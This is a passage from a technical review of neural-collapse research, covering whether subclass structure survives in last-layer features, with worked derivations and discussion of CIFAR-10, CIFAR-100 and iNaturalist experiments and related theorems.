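The columns of $H$ are the feature vectors, and those of $Y$ are the labels, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A large $\beta$ allows little change between the two layers. Tirer and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\beta$, $H$ has a smaller ratio of within-class to between-class variance than $H_0$. The ratio also fell gradually as they added layers to a fully connected network for CIFAR-10, training each new layer while holding the earlier ones fixed.

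To illustrate what the added term does to subclasses, take one direction that the classifier ignores, and write $a$ for the feature penalty $\lambda_H$ and $b$ for the closeness penalty $\beta$. An image at position $x_0$ in the earlier layer moves to the $x$ that minimises $ax^2+b(x-x_0)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\frac{b}{a+b}\,x_0.$$

Every image shrinks towards zero by the same factor. If $a=99b$, the factor is 0.01 and the variance falls 10,000-fold. Suppose the breed averages were at $1$ and $-1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. After shrinking, they are at $0.01$ and $-0.01$, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The gap between them is still 20 standard deviations, so the breeds are exactly as separable as before, even though almost all of the variation has gone by the measures of collapse.

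These penalties lie far outside the range that Tirer and colleagues analyse, in which $b$ is much larger than $a$ and a single step changes little. With $b=100a$, variation in an ignored direction shrinks by about 1% per step, so the same hundredfold reduction would take about 460 steps. Repeating the step doesn't change the conclusion, because each repetition scales the gap and the scatter equally.

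The conclusion also extends to directions the classifier does use. For an image with label vector $y$ and earlier features $h_0$, setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

$$h=\left(W^\top W+(a+b)I\right)^{-1}\left(b\,h_0+W^\top y\right).$$

All dogs share the same $y$ and $W$, so for any $b$ above zero, the new features within the class are an invertible linear transformation of the old ones plus a constant. Any flat boundary between poodles and beagles in the earlier layer therefore has an exact counterpart in the later one, and breed remains as present as it was. Breed may become less clustered, because k-means depends on distances, and directions that the classifier uses shrink more than the ones it ignores. Breed vanishes only at $b=0$, where the model is again the unconstrained one.

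Neither version is enough to determine what a trained network does. The closeness term only crudely approximates real layers, which apply nonlinear functions and can merge points that were apart. But adding it shows that an optimum can have both strong collapse and perfectly readable subclasses, and that exact collapse in the original model depends on letting the features vary independently of the layers below.

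### Very deep networks

In a deep enough network, features may be nearly as free to move as they are in the unconstrained model. A known criticism of that model is that its penalty on the features may not match the weight penalty a real network incurs to produce them. In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) address this criticism by proving that, in the architectures they study, this weight penalty disappears as the network gets deeper.

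Each block of a residual network adds a small change to its input. For example, if $L$ blocks each multiply a single number by $1+a/L$, together they multiply it by about $e^a$. The sum of the squared weights is $L\cdot(a/L)^2=a^2/L$, which goes to zero as $L$ grows. Many tiny steps can therefore produce the same movement as one large step while adding almost nothing to the weight decay penalty. The proof uses this to build a network that moves the training images to their optimal positions one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each image. Since a deep network can nearly reach the minimum of the unconstrained model, the features of the best deep network must also lie close to an optimum of that model.

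Their version of the model has no feature penalty, but the networks contain layer normalisation, which has a similar effect because it gives every feature vector the same length. If the poodle and the beagle from the example above must have length 1, they become $(0.894, 0.447)$ and $(0.894, -0.447)$, and both score 0.894 for "dog". At $(1,0)$ they would score 1. With the length fixed, a larger component in a direction that doesn't affect the score leaves a smaller component in the direction that does, so removing the breed difference lowers the loss even without a penalty.

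Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for networks with one linear layer per block and a fixed amount of weight decay, every global optimum is approximately collapsed. The distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so quadrupling the depth about halves it. They measure variability with the trace ratio, which includes the ignored directions. This result counters the objection that collapse is an artefact of a model without images, because these networks receive real inputs and process all of them with the same weights.

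The theorem assumes classes of equal size and no duplicate training images. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, it also assumes that identical contexts always have the same label. That excludes ordinary language-model pretraining, where the same words can have many continuations. With the more common design of two linear layers per block, the total squared weight in the one-number example no longer vanishes with depth, and the proof works only if weight decay in all layers but the last weakens as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues know of datasets that do not collapse even in the limit when weight decay is constant, and they leave open how close the optimum comes to collapse in general.

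Their construction would need more than 50,000 blocks for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They therefore tested networks of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of film reviews. They trained these networks for 5,000 epochs, more than ten times as long as Papyan and colleagues did. The collapse measures improved with depth, although the researchers left out some runs that did not converge.

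Súkeník and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible weights, but it does not establish that gradient descent finds them or how long that would take. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Collapse by Design* that standard cross-entropy training rarely reaches the optimum. One obstacle is applying weight decay only to the classifier. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing the classifier by ten leaves the scores unchanged but cuts the penalty to a hundredth, so an optimizer can keep lowering the objective by rescaling, without bringing the images of a class relatively closer together. Koromilas and colleagues propose losses that fix the lengths of both the features and the classifier weights. They report that these losses matched the final state of cross-entropy training on four of five collapse measures in under 7.5% of the iterations.

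Proofs about the training process itself cover narrower cases. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that gradient flow on squared error leads to variability collapse and a small training loss in a three-layer network, in the limit where its first two layers are extremely wide. If the classes are well separated in the input data, the error on new data can vanish at the same time.

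## CIFAR-10 with ten classes merged into five

These proofs don't establish whether a real network still separates the subclasses of a label after it collapses. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into five labels. The networks never received the original ten labels, so the researchers could use them afterwards to check whether the classes within each merged label were still separate.

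The researchers numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and merged each pair whose numbers differ by five. This gave the labels airplane-and-dog, automobile-and-frog, bird-and-horse, cat-and-ship, and deer-and-truck, each with 5,000 training images from each of its two classes. The class numbers have no meaning, so the pairing is close to random. When the researchers drew the pairs at random instead, they observed the same behaviour.

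### Nine training settings

The main network was a ResNet-18 trained with SGD. The researchers ran every combination of three initial learning rates and three weight decay strengths. The nine runs reached the following training errors.

| Initial learning rate | Weight decay 0.005 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Weight decay 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not close to zero | zero | zero |
| 0.01 | zero | zero | zero |
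| 0.001 | zero | below 0.5% | below 0.5% |

The two settings that ended just below 0.5% may not have reached the 99.9% accuracy that marks the terminal phase. Six settings certainly reached it, including the one used for the main results (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0005).

Yang and colleagues treated the five merged labels as the classes and computed the NC1 ratio and a measure of how far the class means were from equal spacing. Both fell during training, much as in earlier experiments, so the network had collapsed by the usual measures. But the NC1 ratio does not measure any difference between airplanes and dogs that lies outside the four directions spanned by the five class means.

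### Distances between the original classes

The researchers' second measure covers every direction of the features. For two original classes $i$ and $j$ with $n_i$ and $n_j$ images, they averaged the squared distance over every pair made of one image from each class:

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_in_j}\sum_{u=1}^{n_i}\sum_{v=1}^{n_j}\left\|h_u^{(i)}-h_v^{(j)}\right\|^2.$$

A heatmap of the resulting ten-by-ten table shows small distances as dark. If the features depended only on the labels used in training, an airplane would lie as close to a dog as to another airplane. The heatmap would have three equally dark lines: the diagonal, which compares each class with itself, and a parallel line on either side, which compares the two classes in each merged pair. If the features depended only on the original classes, only the diagonal would be dark.

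The heatmaps of the trained network fell between these two patterns. The diagonal darkened first. At that stage the features formed ten groups, one per original class, although the network was trained with only five labels. The side lines appeared later, as the merged classes moved together. By the end, long after the training error reached zero, all three lines were dark, but the diagonal was still clearly the darkest.

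Part of this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. Writing $\mathrm{Var}_i$ for the total variance of class $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its mean,

$$D_{ij}=\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j+\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2,\qquad D_{ii}=2\,\mathrm{Var}_i.$$

The entry for airplane and dog can therefore never be smaller than the average of the airplane and dog entries on the diagonal, whatever the network has learned. The excess is the squared distance between the two class means. Chance alone would produce only a tiny excess. For two random halves of 10,000 similar images, it would be about one part in 5,000, too small to see in a heatmap. A visible difference therefore shows that airplanes and dogs had different means, but not that they formed separate clusters, because two broad, overlapping clouds with different centres would produce the same pattern.

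Yang and colleagues also trained a network for 1,000 epochs, almost three times as long as usual. The diagonal was still darker than the side lines, and a t-SNE map of the airplane-and-dog images still showed two groups. They concluded that the labels do not destroy the structure that comes from the images, "at least not within a normal training budget". The structure might still disappear with even longer training. But if the gap between the two original classes only kept shrinking, they would remain separable as long as the scatter within each class shrank as fast as the gap, as it does in the model that ties features to an earlier layer.

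### Recovering ten classes from five labels

To find out how much of the original classification remained, the researchers ran a test that they call Cluster-and-Linear-Probe. It has four steps:

1. Take the features of the training images and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Within each merged label, run k-means on the two-dimensional points with two centres. The five labels yield ten clusters.
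3. Treat the clusters as class labels, and fit a linear probe that predicts them from the full features of the training images.
4. Apply the probe to the CIFAR-10 test images and compare its answers with the ten true classes, using the best of all possible matchings of clusters to classes.

The third step is needed because t-SNE arranges a fixed set of points and gives no rule for placing new ones. The probe turns the grouping of the training images into a rule that also applies to test images.

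The probe classified over 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a probe fitted with the true classes or a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. Exact collapse to five points would have limited the accuracy to 50%, by the argument that Hui and colleagues applied to two points.

Unlike an ordinary probe scored on test images, this test also provides evidence about the training features, because k-means clustered only the training images. If the training features of airplanes and dogs had been indistinguishable, k-means would have divided those images without regard to class, and a probe fitted to that division could not have identified the classes of new images. The training features must therefore still have distinguished the two classes, even though their NC1 ratio was small.

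### How much help the test had

Choosing the best matching raises the score only slightly. If a probe always identified the merged label but split each pair without regard to the original class, the better of the two matchings would score about 51% on the 2,000 test images in each pair.

Setting k-means to find two clusters per label helped much more. A researcher looking for unknown subtypes of a disease would not know how many clusters to look for. The test shows that someone who knows how many classes each label contains can recover them, but it does not show that this number can be inferred from the features.

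A t-SNE map can show a gap that k-means might miss in the 512-dimensional features. This is because scatter spread thinly over hundreds of directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores such a uniform addition. But neither t-SNE nor k-means had access to the original classes, so exaggerated gaps in the map cannot explain why the clusters matched those classes.

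The score also makes it unlikely that each label formed one continuous cloud that changed gradually from airplanes to dogs. As a rough guide, suppose the test images of the two classes formed bell-shaped clouds of equal size and width along the direction that best separates them. Sorting 93% of the images correctly would require the centres to be about three standard deviations apart, and a dip appears between the clouds once the centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

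The choice of pairs is a more serious limitation. Four of the five labels combine an animal with a vehicle, and the fifth combines birds with horses. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs or automobiles and trucks, had different labels, so the network had to learn to tell them apart. To separate airplane-and-dog from cat-and-ship, for example, it had to distinguish dogs from cats and airplanes from ships. The five-label task therefore required most of the distinctions in the ten-class task. Airplanes and dogs also look so different that the network probably needed different cues to recognise each, and traces of those cues could easily remain in the last layer. A network trained on the label "dog" has less need to use different cues for poodles and beagles.

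Hui and colleagues grouped the classes into vehicles and animals, which is closer to this natural case. That may partly explain why longer training harmed later learning of the original classes in their experiment, although they measured this by retraining the whole network. Yang and colleagues found less distinct groups with the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100.

### Ten classes split into twenty

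In a reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly assigned each image in every CIFAR-10 class to one of two new labels for that class, which gave twenty labels with about 2,500 training images each. Nothing in a picture of a frog indicates which of the two frog labels it has, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising individual images.

Under NC2, the two frog labels should end up no closer to each other than to either of the truck labels. Early in training, the distance matrix instead showed ten groups, each containing both halves of an original class. By the end of training, the two halves of each class had moved apart, but they were still closer to each other than to the other classes.

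This result shows that image similarity still affected the last layer when the labels favoured a different arrangement. Zhu and colleagues could not have seen this effect in their random-label networks, because every pair of random classes was equally similar. The result concerns the spacing between labels, so it does not show that subclasses survive within a label.

### A theorem about early training

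Yang and colleagues also proved that subclasses form separate groups in a simple network. Its inputs come from four bell-shaped clusters in $d$ dimensions. An input from cluster $p$ has the form $x_i=\mu^{(p)}+\xi_i$. The cluster means $\mu^{(p)}$ have length $\tau$ and are at right angles to one another, and the noise $\xi_i$ has standard deviation $\kappa$ in every direction. Each cluster contains $n/4$ training examples. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label $-1$.

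The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units and computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma(w_r^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\tfrac13z^3\ \text{ for } |z|\le1,$$

where $\sigma$ continues as a straight line outside that range. The features $h(x)$ are the $m$ values $\sigma(w_r^\top x)$. The second layer simply adds them up and stays fixed, so training changes only the weights $w_r$, which start as random numbers with standard deviation $\omega$. Gradient descent minimises the unhinged loss, $-yf(x)/2$, where $y$ is the label.

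The theorem covers a sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$ and a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\omega\tau^3)$. With high probability, any two examples $x_1,x_2$ from cluster 1 and any example $x_3$ from cluster 2 then satisfy

$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\ll\|h(x_1)-h(x_3)\|.$$

The features of cluster 1 are thus much closer to one another than to cluster 2's, even though both clusters have the same label. The proof also requires the noise and the starting weights to lie within certain ranges, and $n$ to be much smaller than $d^{1/3}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, the cube root of which is about 14.5, so at that size the condition would allow only a handful of training images.

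Examples from the same cluster end up with similar features because hidden units learn the cluster's shared mean faster than the noise particular to each example. Let $\zeta=w_r^\top\mu^{(1)}$ be the alignment of one hidden unit with the mean of cluster 1. Each step of gradient descent increases $\zeta$ by about $\eta\tau^2\zeta^2/8$, because all $n/4$ examples in the cluster push the weights in the direction of that mean. The alignment with the noise of a single example grows by only about $\eta\kappa^2d\,\zeta^2/(2n)$, because only that example pushes in that direction. The unit therefore learns the mean roughly $n\tau^2/(4\kappa^2d)$ times faster than the noise.

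Clusters 1 and 2 get different features because of the random starting weights. For the label $+1$, each step increases $\zeta$ by an amount proportional to $\zeta^2$, so a positive $\zeta$ grows faster and faster, while a negative one moves towards zero and slows down. About a quarter of the hidden units start with a positive alignment to cluster 1 and a negative one to cluster 2. These units end up responding strongly to cluster 1 and hardly at all to cluster 2, although this difference doesn't help the network fit the labels.

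The theorem covers early training, not the terminal phase. Its time limit ends training while the alignments are still at most 1/2, before rapid growth takes them out of the range where $\sigma$ is cubic. The unhinged loss is also realistic only at this stage, because it is a straight-line approximation, up to a constant, to the two-label form of cross-entropy when the output is close to zero. Unlike cross-entropy, it has no minimum, and its gradient with respect to the output is as large for an example the network classifies confidently and correctly as for one it gets wrong. The proof does not establish that the features of either label collapse. It helps explain why the features group by original class early in training, but not why those groups were still there at the end.

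Late training is closer to the setting of Wu and Mondelli, whose three-layer network does collapse. They prove that any weights with a small loss and a small gradient approximately satisfy NC1, with how closely depending on the remaining loss and gradient. The two theorems are compatible because theirs limits only the size of the remaining within-class variation.

Yang and colleagues complemented the theorem with experiments on artificial data. They drew 500 points from each of eight Gaussian clusters, merged the clusters in pairs and trained a small fully connected network for 1,000 steps. They then divided the average squared distance between merged clusters by the average squared distance within a cluster. If both clusters in a pair have total variance $v$, this ratio equals

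$$1+\frac{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}{2v},$$

so a value near 1 means that the two clusters have nearly the same average features. The ratio increased with the number of input dimensions and with the number of hidden units. Weight decay had no effect on it, which is what one would expect if weight decay shrank the gap and the scatter in the same proportion. When the researchers placed the two clusters of a pair close together in the input data, the structure inside the label became weaker.

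### The VGG exception

The CIFAR-10 result depended on the type of network. A DenseNet-121 behaved like the ResNet-18 in both the distance matrices and the recovery test. In a VGG network, however, all three dark lines appeared almost at once and stayed nearly equally dark throughout training. Yang and colleagues could not explain this result, which they describe as neural collapse without any ability to distinguish the original classes, even early in training.

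The heatmaps alone do not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose the features of two classes each have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 500 directions, and the class means are 6 apart. The average squared distance is then 1,000 within a class and 1,036 between the classes. Few readers would notice a 3.6% difference in a heatmap, yet a flat boundary halfway between the means would classify more than 99.8% of the images correctly. Fitting a linear probe to the VGG features with the true classes would show whether the classes were indistinguishable or just too close together to tell apart in the distance matrix.

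One possible explanation is that the extra connections in ResNet and DenseNet, which a VGG network lacks, preserve differences between images that aren't needed to predict the labels. But the architectures differ in other ways, and the experiment did not test the effect of these connections separately. The VGG network did not show ten groups even at epoch 20, so long training is unlikely to have removed them.

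Some of the nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay produced clearer groups than others. Yang and colleagues left the reasons for future work and cautioned that the structure may not appear in every network.

### Later work on coarse labels and fading structure

The closest later studies changed the setting instead of repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes an AlexNet-style network (an older convolutional design) trained on only four labels. The researchers derived these labels from the main directions of variation in a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The four groups overlapped in the original network but occupied separate regions in the new one. This shows that coarse labels can reorganise the largest differences between features. The comparison used only the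 two main directions of variation in an earlier layer, so a small gap between subclasses could easily go unnoticed.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Structure Before Collapse*, arguing that structure inherited from the inputs is temporary. They cite the CIFAR-10 experiment as an apparent contradiction of neural collapse and offer their own results as an explanation. They trained small transformers on artificial languages in which they knew every similarity between inputs in advance. The simplest language had eight labels, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes, such as "red circle". Each of the 800 inputs consisted of a unique identification number, a shade such as dark red, and a variant of the shape.

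Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity between the features of every two examples and correlated these values with two predictions. In the first, similarity depends on how many attributes two examples share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue square. In the second, similarity depends only on their labels. The correlation with the shared-attribute prediction rose early, almost to 1 in some networks, and then declined. The correlation with the label-only prediction kept rising over 10,000 epochs. Both trends were stronger in larger networks, so the early structure did not arise simply because the networks had too little room for eight separate labels.

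Pairs with the same label also share all their attributes, which could inflate the first correlation. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using only pairs with different labels, and the correlation again rose and fell. The fall is evidence that the pattern faded, because shrinking all the differences in the same proportion would not change the correlation. In two more complicated languages, the correlation rose and fell similarly, but some of the early structure remained at the end. With the most complex grammar, the narrower networks retained more of it than the wider ones.

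These results are more relevant to the CIFAR-10 experiment with twenty labels than to the one with five. Four labels include "red", so the similarity that faded was between different labels, as with the two random halves of the frog class. Dark red and light red circles, which share the label "red circle", would correspond to airplanes and dogs under one label. The two predictions don't distinguish between shades of red, so they don't test whether a network still separated the shades after the labels had collapsed.

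Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the rise and fall in a simpler model, which adds up a learned vector for each input word, scales the sum to length one and applies a linear classifier. They proved that the first step of gradient descent moves the features towards the pattern of shared attributes under certain starting conditions, and that only the label pattern remains if training reaches a global minimum. Without the scaling, the model converged to the pattern of shared attributes instead. A standard ResNet-18 does not fix the length of its last-layer features, so the simpler model gives no clear prediction for the CIFAR-10 networks.

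## CIFAR-100 trained on its twenty natural superclasses

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, most merged labels paired an animal with a vehicle. Real subtypes, such as dog breeds or forms of a disease, usually look much more alike. CIFAR-100 allows a fairer test because its creators sorted its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. The flowers superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Each class has 500 training images, so a network trained on the superclasses gets 2,500 images of flowers, none labeled by kind.

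### Official and random groupings

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official labels and drew t-SNE maps of its last-layer features. In the superclass "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. Among the "non-insect invertebrates", crabs and lobsters overlapped, and the other three classes were more distinct. The researchers then assigned the 100 classes to 20 labels at random and trained again. The five classes under each random label formed much clearer groups than the five under each official label.

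They concluded that the network separates subclasses to the extent that they differ in meaning, and that the similarities it learns agree well with human judgment. But random grouping also changes what the network has to learn, as it did with CIFAR-10. Crabs and lobsters have only a 4 in 99 chance of sharing a random label, so the network almost certainly has to tell them apart, which it never has to do with the official labels. The clearer groups could come from this extra requirement, from the greater differences between the classes under each label, or from both.

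The overlap in the maps also doesn't prove that the network lost the distinction between subclasses. As with the heatmaps of the VGG network, scatter over hundreds of directions can hide a gap that a linear probe would easily find. Many of the nearest neighbours of a crab image could then be lobsters, so a t-SNE map could mix the two.

### Four measures of structure inside a class

In a much larger study, *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) measured subclass structure numerically. They proposed that networks classify new images well partly because they find clusters inside the classes they learn. To test this, they trained more than 500 networks. They trained Wide ResNets, which have more units per layer than ordinary ResNets, on either the 20 superclasses or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

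The researchers varied eight settings: learning rate, batch size, optimizer (SGD or Adam), weight decay, data augmentation, width, depth and dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. This gave 192 combinations for each ResNet task and 144 for VGG. Training lasted at most 250 epochs, and most networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy.

They designed four measures and computed them on the training images. The first two use the subclass labels that the network never received.

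Neuron selectivity measures how well a single neuron distinguishes one subclass from the rest of its superclass. In a convolutional layer, "neuron" here means a whole feature map, represented by its largest value anywhere in the image. If the neuron's values have mean $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$ for the subclass, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ for the rest of the superclass, its selectivity is

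$$\frac{\mu_C-\mu_R}{\sigma_C+\sigma_R}.$$

For two bell-shaped groups of equal width, a threshold halfway between the means sorts about 84% of each group correctly when selectivity is 1, and about 98% when it is 2. For each subclass, the researchers averaged the selectivity of the 30 most selective neurons in the whole network. They then took the median of these averages over all 100 subclasses.

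The silhouette score does something similar for a whole layer. For each image, let $a$ be its average distance to other images of its own subclass, and $b$ its average distance to those of the nearest other subclass. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The score is close to 1 if the subclasses form tight, separate groups and around 0 if they overlap. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. They averaged the scores of the five best layers of each ResNet and again took the median over subclasses.

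The other two measures need no subclass labels. The neuron variance ratio is $\sigma_{class}/\sigma_{all}$, the standard deviation of a neuron's values within one training class divided by its standard deviation over all training images. It can exceed 1 if a neuron responds strongly to some images of one class and hardly at all to other classes. It was 2.47 for one neuron in the study. The layer variance ratio is the same comparison applied to cosine distances between pairs of images in a layer. Both ratios include any variation within a class, whether it comes from subclasses or from peculiarities of individual images.

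### Less variance, same order

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer computed the four measures separately for each layer and averaged the results over 64 networks of equal depth. All four tended to rise from the early layers to the later ones. In the last hidden layer, the two variance ratios fell sharply, but selectivity and the silhouette score did not. The researchers suspect that the ratios fell because the images of each class gather into tight clusters just before the classifier.

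An invented neuron shows why the two kinds of measure can diverge. Suppose its value averages 3 for rockets and 1 for the other four classes in their superclass, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the two groups. Its selectivity is $(3-1)/(0.5+0.5)=2$, and its standard deviation over the whole superclass is 0.94. The next layer could change these values in two ways:

| | Gap between rockets and the rest | Standard deviation in each group | Selectivity | Standard deviation of the superclass |
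|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Every image moves 90% of the way to the superclass mean | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.094 |
| Only the gap disappears | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the spread over all training images stays the same, the neuron variance ratio falls tenfold in the second row, but rockets are as easy to recognise as before. In the third row, the ratio falls only by about half, although the neuron no longer distinguishes rockets. The silhouette score behaves much like selectivity, because shrinking $a$ and $b$ by the same factor does not change it.

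The pattern in the real networks resembles the second row. Images in the same superclass moved closer together relative to the rest of the data, but the subclasses stayed about as distinct from one another, relative to their own scatter, as they were in earlier layers. The model that ties features to an earlier layer also predicts this.

Two limitations weaken this evidence against the strong reading of neural collapse. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did not compute the NC1 ratio, and three quarters of their settings used no weight decay, so the networks may not have collapsed very far. They also measured selectivity in each layer using only its five most selective neurons. The layers widen with depth, from 32 neurons to 256 in the standard ResNets, and the top five of 256 will tend to look more selective than the top five of 32 even by chance, so part of the rise in selectivity may come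 from the choice of neurons. The silhouette score uses the whole layer and does not have this problem.

### Correlation with test accuracy

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's main result is that networks with more structure inside their classes classified new images better. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. A pair agrees if the network with more measured structure also has the higher test accuracy. The coefficient is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from $-1$ to 1. They computed a separate coefficient for variations in each of the eight settings and averaged them, to keep any one setting from dominating the result.

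For comparison, they computed four measures of sharpness, which is how much a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. Sharpness had been the most promising predictor of test accuracy in an earlier large study. The results for the ResNets trained on the 20 superclasses were as follows.

| Measure | Total score | When data augmentation varies | When batch size varies |
|---|---|---|---|
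| Neuron selectivity | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Silhouette score | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Neuron variance ratio | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Layer variance ratio | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Four sharpness measures | 0.37 to 0.47 | −0.58 to 0.42 | 0.51 to 0.94 |

If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.70 to 0.73 means that 85% to 87% of the pairs agree, compared with 69% to 74% for the sharpness measures. Data augmentation accounts for part of this advantage. Averaged over the other seven settings, the coefficient is 0.66 to 0.69 for the clustering measures and 0.41 to 0.55 for the sharpness measures. The advantage was also smaller for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, where the layer variance ratio had a coefficient of 0.70 and the best sharpness measure 0.68.

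These correlations support a link between structure inside classes and accuracy on new images across many ways of training, but they don't show that the structure causes the accuracy. Changing the learning rate or adding augmentation affects many properties of a network, and a network that learns better visual features for any reason would probably both distinguish more subclasses and make fewer mistakes. To test causation, one would have to strengthen or remove the subclass structure while leaving everything else alone, and then measure the accuracy. Carbonnelle acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), that the causal interpretation still rests on "sophisticated correlation measures and informal arguments".

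The researchers made some design choices, such as taking medians over subclasses and using cosine distances, because these gave slightly better results, so the scores are probably a little higher than measures fixed in advance would give. A high correlation also does not show how much subclass information a network keeps, because halving every network's selectivity would leave the ranking unchanged. The measures use the best neurons or layers anywhere in the network, so they are weak evidence about the last layer.

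The thesis adds a fifth measure that uses only the network's output. It blends two training images of the same superclass in varying proportions and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops. If the network treats subclasses as separate groups, the probability should drop more when the two images come from different subclasses. This measure scored only 0.48, about the same as the best sharpness measure. It comes closest to testing whether the output depends on the subclass, but the network saw nothing like these blended images in training, so the drops are hard to interpret.

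### Neurons that respond to one subclass

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that selectivity predicted test accuracy almost as well when they used only the most selective neuron for each subclass instead of 30. The correlation with one neuron per subclass was 0.69, although the ResNets contained between 1,920 and 2,880 neurons.

They looked at these neurons in a ResNet that classified 82.31% of the test images into the correct superclass. The most selective neuron responded to rockets. During training, its values for rockets gradually separated from its values for the rest of the superclass, as if it had been trained to detect rockets. Rays, which the network learned under the label "fish", had the median selectivity, and their most selective neuron showed a much weaker separation. Very few subclasses had a neuron as selective as the one for rockets.

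A linear probe could still find the other subclasses in the features, because it can combine weak signals from many neurons. If two subclasses differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 neurons, and the neurons vary independently within each subclass, the best weighted sum separates them by three standard deviations. Each neuron's selectivity would be 0.15, but a probe could classify about 93% of the images correctly.

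To find out how selective neurons arise, Carbonnelle trained small fully connected networks on artificial data with 30 known clusters divided between two classes. Within each class, training raised a neuron's average response to the clusters that already activated it most and lowered its response to those that activated it least. Some neurons ended up separating clusters within a class more strongly than clusters from different classes. He calls this a winner-take-most mechanism. It resembles the process in Yang and colleagues' theorem, where a hidden unit that starts out slightly aligned with one cluster becomes more aligned with it.

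### Common and rare features

That account does not explain why rockets get their own neuron while most subclasses don't. A theory of label granularity (how finely the training labels divide the data) suggests a reason. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* that under certain assumptions about the images, a network trained on coarse labels learns the features common to a whole superclass but hardly learns those specific to one subclass.

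In their model, an image consists of many small patches. Some contain a feature shared by the whole superclass, about as many contain a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. All features are orthogonal and equally strong. The network has one convolutional layer followed by a fixed sum, and it is trained with SGD on cross-entropy.

At the start of training, a few neurons happen to respond to each feature, and the network's response to shared and subclass features is about equal. If a superclass has $k$ equally common subclasses, the shared feature appears in every image, but each subclass feature appears in only one image out of $k$. The neurons that detect the shared feature therefore grow about $k$ times faster. Once they are strong enough to predict the labels, the loss is small and its gradient fades, which leaves little to drive the growth of the other neurons. For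 images with $d$ numbers per patch, the response to the shared feature ends up proportional to $\log d$, and the response to a subclass feature is at most of order

$$\frac{\log d}{k}.$$

With enough subclasses, this becomes negligible, and the theorem rules out recovery within any training time that is polynomial in $d$.

The network then classifies ordinary new images correctly but often fails on hard ones that lack the shared feature. In Hong and colleagues' example, a network that tells cats from dogs by their ears is given a close-up of a cat's fur. If the training labels name the subclasses instead, each subclass feature appears as often within its label as the shared feature does. The network therefore learns both kinds of feature and can classify the hard images too.

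This result seems to contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, in which clusters with the same label get different features, but the main difference is in the data. In their theorem, two clusters with the same label have no feature in common, so the network can learn the label only by learning something about each cluster. Random groupings of classes are closer to that case, while crabs and lobsters, which share claws and shells, are closer to the model of Hong and colleagues. Rockets may fall in between. They belong to an official superclass but look little like the lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors that share their label, so the network may need a separate detector for them.

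The theorem is less conclusive for superclasses as small as CIFAR-100's. With $k=5$, the same scaling would make the response to a subclass feature about a fifth as strong as the response to the shared one, and a linear probe could compensate for the difference if the noise is small enough. The proof also assumes that every training image contains the shared feature. Real training sets include crabs with their claws out of view, and a network that fits every image must use some other cue or memorise the ones without the feature. Hong and colleagues acknowledge leaving out hard training images, but they suspect that a network with limited data might overfit before it learned the rarer features from those images.

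Their experiments test whether training on finer labels improves accuracy on coarse ones, as the theory implies. They used iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things with 11 broad groups at the top of its hierarchy. They first trained ResNet-34 networks on labels of varying fineness, then retrained them on the 11 groups. Finer biological labels lowered the final error as long as there were fewer than about 1,000 labels. Still finer labels raised it again, and giving every image its own label led to a very high error.

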